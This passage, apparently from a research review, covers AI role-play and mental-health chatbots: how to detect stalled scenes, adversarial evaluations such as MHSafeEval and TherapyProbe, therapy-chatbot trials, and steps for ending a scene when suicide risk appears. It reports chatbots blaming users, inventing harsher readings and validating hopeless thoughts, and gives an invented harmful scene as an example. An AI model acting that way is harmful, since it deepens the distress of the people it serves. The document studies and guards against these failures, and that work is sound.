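| Replies become short or merely agreeable | Length and content compared with the user's own baseline | The user is tired or typing on a phone |

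Similarity alone is a poor trigger. "I failed because I'm stupid" and "I failed because I only slept two hours" may have similar embeddings, but the second contains a new explanation. *ReDepress* (2025), which looks for signs of depression relapse in social media posts, draws on research on rumination, the habit of repeatedly going over the same events, to separate brooding from reflection. Someone who is brooding might ask why bad things always happen to them, while someone who is reflecting might ask what they could do differently next time. A system that labels messages this way could let reflection continue, however long it lasts. The labels come from posts, though, so a developer would need to check them on conversations.

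Reassurance can also keep a user stuck. Suppose Priya is rehearsing a talk with her boss about a mistake. She asks the model, which is playing her boss, whether he's angry. He says no. She feels better for two turns, then asks again, and by turn 20 she has asked six times. Some of Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder used reassurance this way, as a ritual for managing anxiety. In general, the judge was least concerned about conversations with users who had this disorder or sought reassurance. The chatbots may have handled these users well, but the ten-turn conversations may also have been too short for comforting answers to become a visible problem.

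A test's design can also hide stagnation. In EmoAgent, the model that managed the conversations had to prevent loops and introduce new topics, so the test would not reveal a character that would keep a real user on the same worry for an hour.

Returning to the same worry isn't always a bad sign. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders described using language models to break anxious spirals into manageable steps. Someone who brings up the same fear every evening but leaves with a different small step each time isn't stuck. The system should look for changes between conversations as well as within them.

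### How therapists detect a lack of progress

Psychotherapy has a more developed method for detecting stagnation, though it works over weeks. Patients regularly fill in questionnaires, and software compares their scores with those of earlier patients. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes how advanced systems draw a curve of expected progress with a band of normal variation around it. If a patient's symptoms are much worse than expected, the therapist gets an alert that the patient is "not on track".

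Therapists need help recognizing which patients are likely to deteriorate. In one study that de Jong and colleagues describe, clinicians predicted deterioration in 3 of 550 patients, but 40 deteriorated. Kindness and hope can also keep an unsuccessful treatment going. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* mentions patients who feel supported or fear getting worse, and therapists who don't want to disappoint them. The patients' reasons apply just as well to users of a companion app, whose developer may also earn money from their continued use.

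Monitoring has small benefits. The largest meta-analysis in the review combined 58 studies and found that feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations overall and 0.17 among patients who weren't on track. Other estimates for those patients reached 0.35 to 0.49 when therapists also received tools for finding and addressing what was blocking progress. Some recent studies found no benefit from alerts alone, and an alert without guidance may demoralise the therapist. A chatbot that says the conversation seems stuck but then repeats the same question would probably be no more effective.

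Thresholds for stopping are a problem even in therapy. *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* cites figures from over 6,000 patients in routine care, of whom 56% showed no reliable change and another 8% deteriorated. A rule that stopped treatment when a patient showed no reliable change would stop it for more than half of them, including people for whom staying the same was an achievement.

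A developer could build an expected curve for role-play by collecting distress ratings before and after each scene. Suppose earlier users who started at 7 averaged 5 after four rehearsals, with most between 3 and 7. The system would flag a similar user who is at 9 after four rehearsals. Someone still at 7 would be just inside the expected range, so stagnation would need its own rule, such as no improvement over four rehearsals. These numbers are invented, and the real curve would depend on the kind of scene. Someone rehearsing a job interview should improve faster than someone using a companion to cope with bereavement.

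### Changing the approach before stopping

Two 2026 studies of therapy conversations seem to disagree about what models do wrong when a conversation isn't progressing. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) sorted therapists' turns into ten "moves", such as asking a question, challenging a belief and planning an action, and compared human therapists with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. The models asked far more questions and often kept probing after the patient had given enough detail to move on, when the human therapist turned to something practical. They continued exercises that a human therapist had begun but rarely started one.

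Lee and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They gave three models short conversations in which the relationship between a client and a chatbot was under strain, and asked for the next reply. The 22 mental health experts rated the replies as only moderately effective, partly because the models moved to problem-solving too soon. The experts were more likely than the models to validate the client's feeling and explore it with an open question.

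The findings could both be right because the tasks differ. Baldo and colleagues followed whole sessions, while Lee and colleagues tested one reply at a tense moment. Neither study measured whether patients got better. Together, the findings suggest that a fixed instruction such as "after five questions, suggest an action" would help some stuck users and annoy others, so the system first needs to identify why the conversation has stalled.

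In Lee and colleagues' study, the models identified the intended broad category of problem in every short conversation, while only 73% of the experts' answers matched it. But the team had written the conversations from a manual that defines the categories, and the models mostly relied on explicit phrases. In one conversation, all seven experts labelled a client's defensiveness as minimal response, a form of withdrawal. A short answer can mean that a client is bored, hurt or unwilling to be told what to do, and a new exercise would suit only the bored client.

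*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator, ALLY, that matches its response to the severity of strain in the dialogue. One model plays a therapist, and another monitors the dialogue for strain. If the strain is small, the therapist checks in for one turn. If it is large, the therapist pauses the exercise and works through four steps: notice the change, explore what felt difficult, acknowledge the therapist's part in it, and agree on how to continue. The system then revises the rest of the plan.

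One simulated client, Marcus, is afraid of going to the cinema alone. The therapist keeps asking for his exact thoughts, and his answers shrink to "I don't know." When the therapist asks how this has felt, Marcus says he felt pushed for details. The therapist keeps the exercise but lets him describe the fear roughly. Like Marcus, clients across the 228 simulated sessions objected to how the therapist did something much more often than to the activity itself, and the system replaced the technique in only seven sessions.

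ALLY's observer detected 97% of the large strains and 81% of the small ones, with false alarms on 0.5% of the other turns. The clients in this test followed scripts for showing strain, so Chai and colleagues warn against expecting the same rates with real people. Twenty licensed therapists rated the strains, repairs and revised plans between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 on average.

With Priya, the model could check in as ALLY does, by leaving the boss's role and asking whether the answers are helping. The wording should leave room for her to disagree. *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* prompts its model to use phrases such as "I wonder if" and never to say "you are catastrophizing". Priya's model could say, "I wonder if we keep coming back to the same question. What would you want to do if he *were* a bit angry?" If she finds a new answer, the rehearsal can continue.

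A stop becomes reasonable if Priya keeps asking after two different approaches, if she says the scene isn't helping, or if her distress also starts to climb. *DIAL* (2025), which simulates users to test a mental-health chatbot, lists "premature wrap-up" among the causes of user distress, such as ending a conversation while the user wants to go on or just after they have shared something sensitive. So if Priya has just revealed that her last boss humiliated her in front of the whole office, the model should respond to that before it suggests a break, even if she has reached the limit.

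There is almost no direct evidence for where to set that limit. None of these studies compared stopping after three repetitive turns with stopping after ten, or followed real users to see whether an interruption helped. Even for a game like Reverie, which already scores progress on every turn, developers would need such a comparison to decide how many zero scores mean a user is stuck. A developer could randomly assign users to a check-in after five or ten turns without a new thought, then ask them the next day how they feel and whether they did anything differently. Until someone does this, a guessed threshold is much easier to defend for a check-in than for closing the scene.

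## Whether generated scenes worsen self-blame and catastrophising

A scene can progress smoothly and still leave the user with a harsher belief than the one they brought to it. This is harder to notice than a stalled scene, which a check-in can rescue. Someone who starts with "I made a mistake at work" could finish with "I'm the reason the whole team failed" without a spike in distress or a repeated question along the way.

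In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, 100 patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic described their experience with chatbots in their own words. Sixteen mentioned using them to analyse complex situations such as conflicts with other people. When a user describes a conflict, the chatbot usually has only that user's account.

Simulations show that chatbots often answer distorted thoughts in ways that could strengthen them. Nobody has yet shown that this leaves people with more self-blame or catastrophising, and trials of therapy chatbots mostly report that symptoms improve. The claims below are graded by type of evidence. "Shown in people" means researchers observed or asked real users, "shown in simulation" means a model or a script played the user, and "inferred" means the claim rests on reasoning from other evidence.

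### Four ways to strengthen a thought

The model can agree with a user's distorted view of events. For example, a user might write that one bad presentation has finished her career, and the model might reply that people do remember these things. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a test in which simulated teenagers proposed harmful ideas to therapy bots. The bots endorsed these ideas in 19 of 60 cases, and nine out of ten backed a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room. The test covered plans rather than beliefs, but a bot that supports a plan also supports the gloomy view behind it.

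The model can also introduce an interpretation that the user never had. In two reported cases, chatbots blamed someone other than the user. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, a therapist objected when the chatbot Pi described a client's girlfriend as reacting with anger and threats, which the therapist considered extreme and possibly unfair without more information. An early version of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, always blamed the user's problems on her parents, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025).

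*Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) compares how four models interpret ambiguous behaviour in short narratives. All four gave more negative readings in a condition labelled "Dep", apparently for depression, than in the condition without a label. For Qwen3-8B, the score rose from 22.7 to 39.2. But negative readings directed at the narrator fell or barely changed, and the models offered more emotional support. Telling a model that someone is depressed may therefore make it interpret events more negatively without making it more critical of the person.

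Vivid detail can worsen catastrophising, especially in role-play. A user may start with a vague fear that nobody will talk to them at a party. A generated scene adds the host's polite smile, the group that closes its circle and the walk home, leaving the user with something like a memory of an evening that hasn't happened.

Finally, the model can leave the thought unchallenged. For example, a user writes that she always drives people away, and the model says this sounds painful and asks what happened next. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* that existing emotional-support models comfort people but overlook the distortions in what they write. Leaving a distortion unchallenged is easily mistaken for good listening, and sometimes it is, since most people don't want to be corrected after every sentence.

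| Route | Chatbots do this | It strengthens the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a distorted reading | Shown in simulation | Inferred |
| Introducing a harsher reading | Shown in simulation | Inferred |
| Adding vivid detail to a feared scene | Shown in people | Inferred |
| Letting the thought pass | Shown in simulation | Inferred |

An agreeable model doesn't always push people towards self-blame. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which a single interaction with a flattering AI made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict. A user who blames her sister will probably blame her more if the model agrees. If she blames herself instead, the model can agree that she ruined everything or flatter her by saying she did nothing wrong, but neither reply helps her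 work out what she was responsible for.

### One thought in two versions of a scene

In an invented example, Elena forgot her friend Jo's birthday dinner, and Jo hasn't answered her messages for eight days. Elena asks a model to play Jo so she can practise apologising. Elena's first line is "I ruined the friendship."

In the harmful version, Jo agrees that the friendship is over. She adds that the others at the table weren't surprised, because Elena has always put herself first. Elena never mentioned the others, so the model has made this up. Jo then describes the empty chair, the candles burning down and the waiter asking whether anyone else was coming. When Elena writes that she does this to everyone she loves, Jo's next line is about the taxi home. Elena closes the app and decides not to contact Jo again. Within four replies, the model has agreed with the thought, added a worse one, given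 it a setting and left an even broader one unchallenged. Part of the problem is that this version is better drama than the helpful one.

In the helpful version, Jo is just as hurt and says she waited an hour and felt stupid. But when Elena says she ruined the friendship, Jo answers that she's angry about the dinner and hasn't decided anything else. The model stops playing Jo and asks Elena what she knows about Jo's silence. Elena remembers that Jo went quiet for two weeks after an argument last year, then rang as if nothing had happened. She rewrites her thought as "I let Jo down, and I don't know yet what she'll do." Then she returns to the scene and practises an apology that doesn't require Jo to comfort her.

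In the helpful version, Elena is still responsible for missing the dinner. If Jo had laughed and forgiven her at once, the scene would have felt nicer but prepared her badly for talking to the real Jo. The model has no information about how the real Jo feels, so anything the character says about the friendship's future is invented, and a user who is already looking for proof may treat it as evidence. For rehearsals, though not for most fiction, a developer could tell the model that characters may express feelings about what happened but may not judge the user's worth or predict how things will end.

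### Blame in MHSafeEval

In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for conversations in which an AI counsellor does damage comparable to that in Elena's invented scene. They classify the counsellor's role by whether the AI or the client started the harm, and whether the AI's involvement was direct or indirect. This gives two direct roles, perpetrator and instigator, and two indirect ones, facilitator and enabler. A counsellor who told Elena, unprompted, that she was a bad friend would be a perpetrator. One who responded to her self-blame with a leading question about whether she makes enough effort with people would be closer to an enabler.

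MHSafeEval combines each of its four roles with seven kinds of harm, making 28 combinations. "Blaming" means wrongly holding clients responsible for their distress. Gaslighting makes clients doubt their own experience, and overpathologising treats a normal reaction as a disorder. The others are toxic language, false statements, dismissiveness and encouraging dependency. Catastrophising is not a separate category, so MHSafeEval provides much better evidence about self-blame than about catastrophising.

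For each combination, a simulated client with one of 58 clinical profiles talks to the counsellor for up to ten turns. A model judge rates the severity of any harm from 1 to 5, and a rating of 2 or more counts as a failure. If the counsellor passes, the program revises the client's approach, for example by bringing up past failures or low confidence, and tries again up to five times. The table shows how often attempts to elicit blaming succeeded.

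| Model playing the counsellor | Blaming before any revision | Blaming after revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 95% | 98% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 86% |
| MiMo V2 Flash | 54% | 96% |

Across all seven kinds of harm, the final failure rates ran from 91% for MiniMax to almost 100% for Gemma.

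The simulated client tries to provoke a particular harm and the program keeps the worst conversation it finds, so these numbers don't describe ordinary use. The threshold is also low. In one example rated 2, a client who keeps losing jobs wonders what is wrong with him, and the counsellor suggests he ask himself whether he is trying hard enough. That's a poor reply, but some human therapists would occasionally give it. Human annotators agreed least about harms in the enabler role, including blaming, so even trained people have trouble telling an honest challenge from misplaced blame.

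The comparison between single replies and whole conversations is more useful for stop conditions. When Lee and colleagues removed the multi-turn interaction, the overall failure rate fell from 98% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 92% to 15% for Llama 3.1. A developer who tests a character's reply to "I ruined the friendship" only once, in a fresh chat, will probably miss most of what the character could say later.

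Claude Haiku 4.5 had a refusal rate of 86% and a failure rate of 97%, so a refusal evidently didn't rule out a harmful reply. The judge rated the models' comprehension highly. They understood what the clients meant but failed to challenge it.

One weakness of MHSafeEval is that gpt-4o-mini played the client, revised its approach and judged the result, so a skewed standard for blame would affect every step. Lee and colleagues do report strong agreement between its judgements and those of human annotators. They left out the largest models because of the cost. The study shows that, in simulation, a determined client can get many models to blame them. It doesn't measure how often models blame people who aren't trying to provoke it, or whether those people believe the blame afterwards.

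### Catastrophising in TherapyProbe

*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) describes "Catastrophizing Amplification", a pattern in which the chatbot validates a catastrophic interpretation instead of gently questioning it, perhaps by telling the user they are right and that it sounds terrible. This is the first of the four routes, applied to fears about the future.

The method searches through possible conversations. A small language model plays a patient with a given condition, a style of relating to others and an attitude to therapy. Software scores the patient's distress, trust and readiness to disclose, and updates the scores after each reply. At each turn the patient follows one of six strategies, such as seeking validation, showing scepticism or expressing more intense distress. The program explores different sequences of strategies and spends more time on those that have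 led to bad replies. Another model checks the conversations for six broad types of failure.

Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source mental-health chatbots with six patients each. When a user asked directly about suicide, all three had given suitable crisis resources in response to 85% to 92% of prompts. The researchers still found 67 distinct ways for conversations to go wrong.

*TherapyProbe* gives no count for Catastrophizing Amplification, one of 23 patterns that Chandra and colleagues drew from the failures. They counted failures only by broad type. The closest type is the "validation spiral", in which the chatbot keeps validating negative thoughts without offering another view or a way to cope. It accounted for 19 of the 67 failures (28%), more than any other type.

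Even that figure can't be read as a rate, because the 67 are distinct failures that a search found, not a share of a known number of conversations. The search also gave a validation spiral a reward of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for a reply that had merely become mechanical, which steered it toward spirals. In a check against human labels, 73% of the spirals that the detector flagged were correct. If that held here, about five of the 19 would be false alarms.

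In the best-described spiral, a user feels down and the chatbot says this is understandable. The user then discloses something darker, and the chatbot says the same. By turns 12 to 15, the user sounds more hopeless than at the start. Three mental-health practitioners who read such transcripts all found them concerning and rated their severity 3.8 out of 5 on average. One psychologist compared the process to practising hopelessness.

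The experiment can't establish that the chatbot's kind replies made the simulated patient worse. The patient could choose to express more distress, and the search favoured sequences that ended badly, so the patient might have become more hopeless whatever the chatbot wrote. The transcripts do show that the chatbot failed to change its approach, which is a fault in itself. Qiu and colleagues' EmoAgent simulations also point to the reinforcement of negative self-perception as a reason for deterioration, but it is similarly uncertain whether this applies to real people. Chandra and colleagues describe their results as design knowledge, not definitive evidence of real-world harm, and want studies with people to test them.

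They suggest counting consecutive replies that only validate the user, then requiring a new perspective or a coping suggestion once the count reaches a limit. A role-play could easily use the same limit as a trigger for briefly leaving the role. The limit should be higher than two, because their library also includes chatbots that offer solutions before establishing what the problem is.

### Scripts for feared situations

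One worry about generated scenes is that a realistic account of a feared event will make the event seem more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave such accounts to real people in *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*. Their chatbot, ImaginalExpoBot, guides users through imaginal exposure, in which they repeatedly picture a situation they fear.

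The user picks one of eight situations, such as a party, a job interview or meeting a new roommate. The chatbot asks about past experiences, the place, what the user would see and hear, the other people, and the user's thoughts and feelings. After about a dozen exchanges, it writes a script in the second person and present tense, with lines like "you step into the crowded room". Another model turns the script into a recording that the user can replay.

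Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 used the tool over two weeks and completed 88 exercises. One said it had helped them prepare for a new roommate without catastrophising, which they knew they tended to do. Another said planning an interview with it had helped a lot. A less satisfied participant felt the chatbot had just repeated what they told it. The therapists who tried the tool expected the recording to cause a small rise in anxiety but thought the anxiety would stay within a useful range.

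This evidence comes from people and points away from harm, but it is very limited. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group, excluded anyone with severe symptoms and collected opinions in a survey at the end. They did not measure catastrophising, so the finding rests on one participant's comment.

The mental-health professionals who helped build the tool recommended everyday, grounded details instead of catastrophic outcomes, so the study doesn't show that a party scene ending with everybody laughing at the user is safe. A general chatbot has no instruction to avoid catastrophic outcomes unless somebody writes one, and a user with social anxiety may well ask for the worst version of a scene. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes an alternative called ExpandXR, in which a therapist watches the generated characters throughout and can turn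 the intensity down or end the scene.

### Therabot and other trials

A trial of Therabot provides stronger evidence that a generative chatbot can help people with mental-health problems. Therabot's developers trained it on dialogues that an expert team wrote to resemble cognitive behavioural therapy. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes the trial, which included 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. Of these, 106 received Therabot and the other 104 went on a waiting list.

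After four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average reduction in depression symptoms of 51%, but the waiting-list group also improved, so some of that reduction would have happened anyway. The difference of 3.5 points is the better estimate of what access to Therabot added. Part of that difference could come from expectation, since people on a waiting list know they aren't getting the treatment.

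The PHQ-9 includes one question about feeling like a failure or having let people down. Both accounts give only total scores, so readers can't distinguish better sleep from less self-blame. The trial makes it unlikely that this chatbot strongly increased self-blame in most users, because their depression would probably not have improved so much if it had. The trial can't rule out harm to a few users, and its chatbot acted as a therapist, not as a companion or a character in a painful scene.

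Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that staff monitoring the conversations intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent about 260 messages each, or roughly 27,600 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100.

That rate is reassuringly low for plainly wrong replies, such as medical advice. It is weak evidence about distorted thoughts, because a supervisor would have no obvious reason to correct a warm reply that left "I ruined the friendship" unchallenged. Heinz has said that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. As of August 2026, Therabot remained available only within approved studies, according to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), so people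 who use AI therapists outside those studies are using other products.

Researchers also count harm differently. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of a chatbot used with group therapy, reports no serious adverse events and no participants who felt worse because of the chatbot. It also describes the Therabot trial as having no adverse events, which seems inconsistent with the 28 staff interventions in that trial unless interventions don't count as adverse events. Excluding them could be reasonable, because a user who discloses suicidal thoughts may have had them already, but a reader who sees only "no adverse events" wouldn't learn that staff had to intervene.

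In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none required them to contact the user. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared a generative version of the chatbot Woebot with a scripted one in a two-week trial of 160 people. A review of all the generated text found no failures of the predefined guardrails. But guardrails only catch what their designers define, and *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* notes that studies report adverse events inconsistently.

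Newer trials also tend not to measure self-blame or catastrophising. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. The small Reverie trial seems to be the only one that assigned people to generated scenes and then measured either self-blame or catastrophising, and both drifted downwards among its ten players.

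Researchers could test this without exposing anyone to a cruel scene. They could ask people to rehearse an apology with a character, and randomly assign each person either a character with ordinary instructions or one that isn't allowed to judge them. A day later, they could ask how responsible each person feels, how likely they think the feared outcome is, and whether they have apologised in real life. Averages alone wouldn't be enough, because a scene that helps nine people out of ten and badly hurts the other could still look successful.

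### What clinicians have seen and what they fear

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) is a treatment for people with intense, unstable emotions and a high risk of self-harm, most often those with borderline personality disorder. Its therapists use validation constantly, so they are good judges of when it goes wrong. They try to validate what is understandable about a reaction while helping the patient change what isn't working. A therapist could validate Elena's distress by telling her that anyone would feel awful after forgetting a friend's birthday, without agreeing that she has ruined the friendship, a claim nobody can yet support.

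For *Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (2026), Liljedahl, Ali and colleagues interviewed 17 Swedish psychologists who practise DBT. One worried that AI would be too good at "validating the invalid", and pointed out that a therapist often has to do the opposite of mirroring the patient. The psychologists also valued the idea of support at night, when patients often need coaching and therapists aren't available.

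Liljedahl and colleagues explain why we can't tell from a reply's wording alone whether it helps. Asking for support during a strong urge to self-harm is a skill for someone who can't yet tolerate the feeling alone, but the same request becomes a way of avoiding fear when the person only wants to hear again that nothing bad will happen. If Elena asks "Jo" for forgiveness every night, even a gentle and accurate answer could keep her from contacting the real Jo.

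In these interviews, the psychologists described what they expected, without a particular chatbot to test. Liljedahl and colleagues knew of no earlier research on such chatbots within DBT. The interviews also don't cover the patients' own experience, and patients might disagree. The claim that chatbots worsen self-blame in people receiving DBT is therefore inferred from the psychologists' expectations.

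*Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 311 psychiatrists and trainees in South Korea, 218 of whom described experiences with generative AI. Some had patients whose delusion-like beliefs grew stronger or whose other symptoms worsened. Others described patients who spent most of the day talking to a chatbot, or who said it understood them better than their family did.

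One patient became angry with their psychiatrist because ChatGPT had suggested a different diagnosis. The psychiatrist's diagnosis was correct, and ChatGPT's was wrong because the patient had mentioned only the symptoms they acknowledged. Self-blame can distort a conversation in the same way. Elena will tell the model about the forgotten dinner but may leave out the six birthdays she remembered, so even a careful model starts from a one-sided account.

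Psychiatrists also told Kim and colleagues about patients who improved. A chatbot eased one patient's isolation, and another became more able to express feelings during treatment. The survey can't be used to estimate how often either outcome occurs, because it asked for memorable experiences and many psychiatrists didn't reply. The answers also don't cover self-blame or catastrophising separately.

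It is often unclear whether heavy chatbot use worsens distress or results from it. One psychiatrist noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed, which could mean that the conversations caused the relapse or that the patients wanted company when they felt worse. Nagata and colleagues describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is a good reason not to treat heavy use by unhappy people as proof that the chatbot made them unhappy, though any particular conversation may still have caused harm.

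### Imagery and "if only" thoughts

Research on imagination gives some indirect support to the worry about vivid scenes, but none of it tests scenes from a chatbot. In laboratory experiments, people who imagined an event have later judged it more likely. A detailed scene could have the same effect by making the feared outcome easier to bring to mind. Yet imaginal exposure also relies on vivid images, and its purpose is to reduce fear. The difference may lie in whether the person stays with the image long enough to find it bearable and learns something new from it.

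The way a story ends may matter as well. *Examining State Affective and Cognitive Outcomes Following Brief Mobile Phone-Based Training Sessions* describes a method that uses stories of about three sentences to loosen anxious interpretations. Each story describes an uncertain situation, and its last word settles what happened. In a session of ten stories, seven end well and one ends badly. In the other two, something bad happens, but the person recovers in a further sentence or two. The researchers kept the bad endings because they wanted people to practise flexible thinking, not just positive thinking.

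If endings can train people to expect friendlier outcomes, a month of scenes with cruel endings might train them to expect crueller ones. This is an inference, and writing tragic stories doesn't necessarily lead someone to catastrophise. Still, a developer of rehearsal scenes could mix good and bad endings, so that the boss sometimes says no and the user then practises what to do next.

"If only" thoughts compare what happened with a better outcome that the person imagines. Elena might think, "If only I'd checked my calendar." The thought can help if it leads her to set a reminder, but it can also make her blame herself more, because she imagines that one small change would have made the evening go well, and so the whole outcome seems to depend on her. People who often think this way tend to report more depression, though this link doesn't show whether one causes the other.

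A language model can turn such a thought into a complete scene. Elena could ask it to replay the dinner as if she had turned up, with Jo hugging her at the door. A classifier that detects distress would score the scene as happy because no sentence in it would be negative. Yet it might hurt her more than an argument would, because it makes the loss look avoidable. Nobody appears to have tested this with generated scenes, and such a scene could also plausibly help someone who needs to grieve.

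Working with self-blaming memories can coincide with improvement. *Longing is good* describes a small intervention in which people returned to memories that made them blame themselves, aiming to turn overgeneralised blame into sadness or longing, which are easier to live with. Their depression scores were lower after a week. This was a proof-of-concept study with structured exercises, so it doesn't show that any scene about guilt will help, but it is a good argument against a stop condition that fires whenever a user mentions blame.

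### Helping users to reframe a thought

Models can also do what the helpful version of Elena's scene requires. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* describes a single-session activity in which GPT-4o guided people to reinterpret something stressful. Participants generally found its replies appropriate and helpful. The study compared people before and after the session without a control group, so writing about the problem or talking to any chatbot might have worked as well. It also mainly examined what people thought of the activity, and did not establish whether every reframing was sound.

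Comfort without reframing isn't necessarily harmful either. The psychologist who compared validation spirals to practising hopelessness thought venting alone makes matters worse. But *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment with young adults in which venting to an AI reduced negative feelings more when they were moderately or highly worked up. That was an immediate change in mood, and a person can feel calmer without changing their beliefs. Still, someone too upset to examine a thought may need to calm down first.

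Users report larger benefits. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, 19 people who used generative AI for their mental health described better moods, less anxiety and improved relationships, and some called the effect life-changing. Several benefits involved working flexibly through role-play, imagery and fiction. Satisfied users are probably more likely to volunteer for such interviews, but their accounts are still evidence that generated scenes can help.

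Developers can also train models to respond to both the feeling and the distorted thought. Zhong and colleagues built a dataset of support conversations labelled by distortion type, intensity and safety risk level. A system with these labels could leave a passing "I'm such an idiot" unchallenged and return to a belief that has grown stronger over several turns. Since therapists often disagree about which distortion a thought contains, the intensity label may be more useful than the type label.

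One of the Korean psychiatrists described a patient who managed this without any special system. The patient wrote down a situation and the emotions that went with it, then asked ChatGPT to help organise what they had written rather than comfort them. They put into words feelings that had been hard to process, and the psychiatrist confirmed that their symptoms improved. It's a single case, and the patient may have been getting better anyway, but a developer could put the same request into a character's instructions.

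## What should happen after a stop

If a user writes that they want to die, the scene has to end, because helping them organise their thoughts isn't enough. This is a bad moment to end it, since the user is upset, the character they were talking to has just disappeared, and the next message comes from software.

### The first few messages

Crisis lines use a framework called QPR, which stands for Question, Persuade, Refer. As Saltz and Leibowicz describe it, ordinary people can learn to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. A role-play needs a longer sequence, because it has a character to remove and a scene that the user may want to return to:

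1. End the scene. The character gets no closing line, and the code discards any reply the model has already started.
2. Speak plainly outside the role. The model says that it is an AI, that the role-play has stopped, and which remark made it stop.
3. Ask directly about safety.
4. Offer help that fits the answer.
5. Stay available while the user decides what to do or waits for someone.
6. Decide whether the scene may resume.

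*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* cites a review which found that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. That research didn't involve chatbots, but it makes it hard for designers to defend avoiding a direct question for fear of putting the idea into somebody's head. The wording also matters, because a question like "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" encourages the person to say no.

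The right help depends on the answer, and so does the decision about resuming. There seems to be no study that compares rules for this in role-play, but a workable set might look like this:

| The user's answer | What the model offers | Whether the scene may resume |
|---|---|---|
| It was only a line | A short explanation of why it asked | Yes, if the user wants to |
| A wish to be dead, or thoughts without any intention to act | Contact with someone they trust, a crisis line and a safety plan | Not that day, and only after a new check |
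| An intention or a plan | An immediate handover, or emergency services if the danger is immediate | Not until a human helper agrees |
| No answer | The question once more, with help left on the screen | Not until the user answers |

A one-day wait before resuming would be too strict for someone who has had passive suicidal thoughts for years and whose therapist recommended the rehearsal, so a clinician could set a different rule for that person. For everyone else, program code should keep the scene closed, because a model that decides when to resume may resume early if the user pleads.

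### Mara's rehearsal, continued

In Mara's rehearsal, the role-play stops right after her remark about not waking up. The brother's name and picture disappear from the screen, and the model writes, "I've stopped playing your brother. This is the AI, outside the role-play. You wrote that it might be easier for everyone if you didn't wake up tomorrow. Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?"

Mara types, "sometimes. i wouldn't do anything." The model thanks her for telling it and asks whether tonight feels different from the other times. She says no, she's just tired of being the one everybody leans on. The model says that sounds exhausting and asks who she would like to have with her this evening. She mentions her neighbour Ana but doesn't want to make a fuss.

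The model suggests a message Mara could send to Ana: "Rough night. Could you come over for a cup of tea?" It also shows a button for the local crisis line and explains that she can use it even if she isn't in immediate danger. Mara sends the message, and Ana answers that she'll be there in ten minutes. "You can keep writing to me until she arrives," the model replies. "Let's leave the conversation with your brother for another day."

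Ana could have been asleep. The model would then ask about a second person or suggest the crisis line again, taking care not to make Mara feel that she had run out of friends.

### De-roling

Kang explains that de-roling, which leads a patient out of a part, is an ethical requirement in drama therapy. Therapists can use physical steps. For example, a patient might take off the character's scarf, move to another chair, say their own name and mention one way they differ from the character.

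A text role-play has no scarf to take off or second chair to move to, so the developer needs other ways to mark the end of the scene. The text can change colour, the model can use the user's own name, and a voice system can switch to a neutral voice. The 5-4-3-2-1 exercise, in which people name five things they can see, four they can feel and so on, may also help because it draws their attention back to their surroundings.

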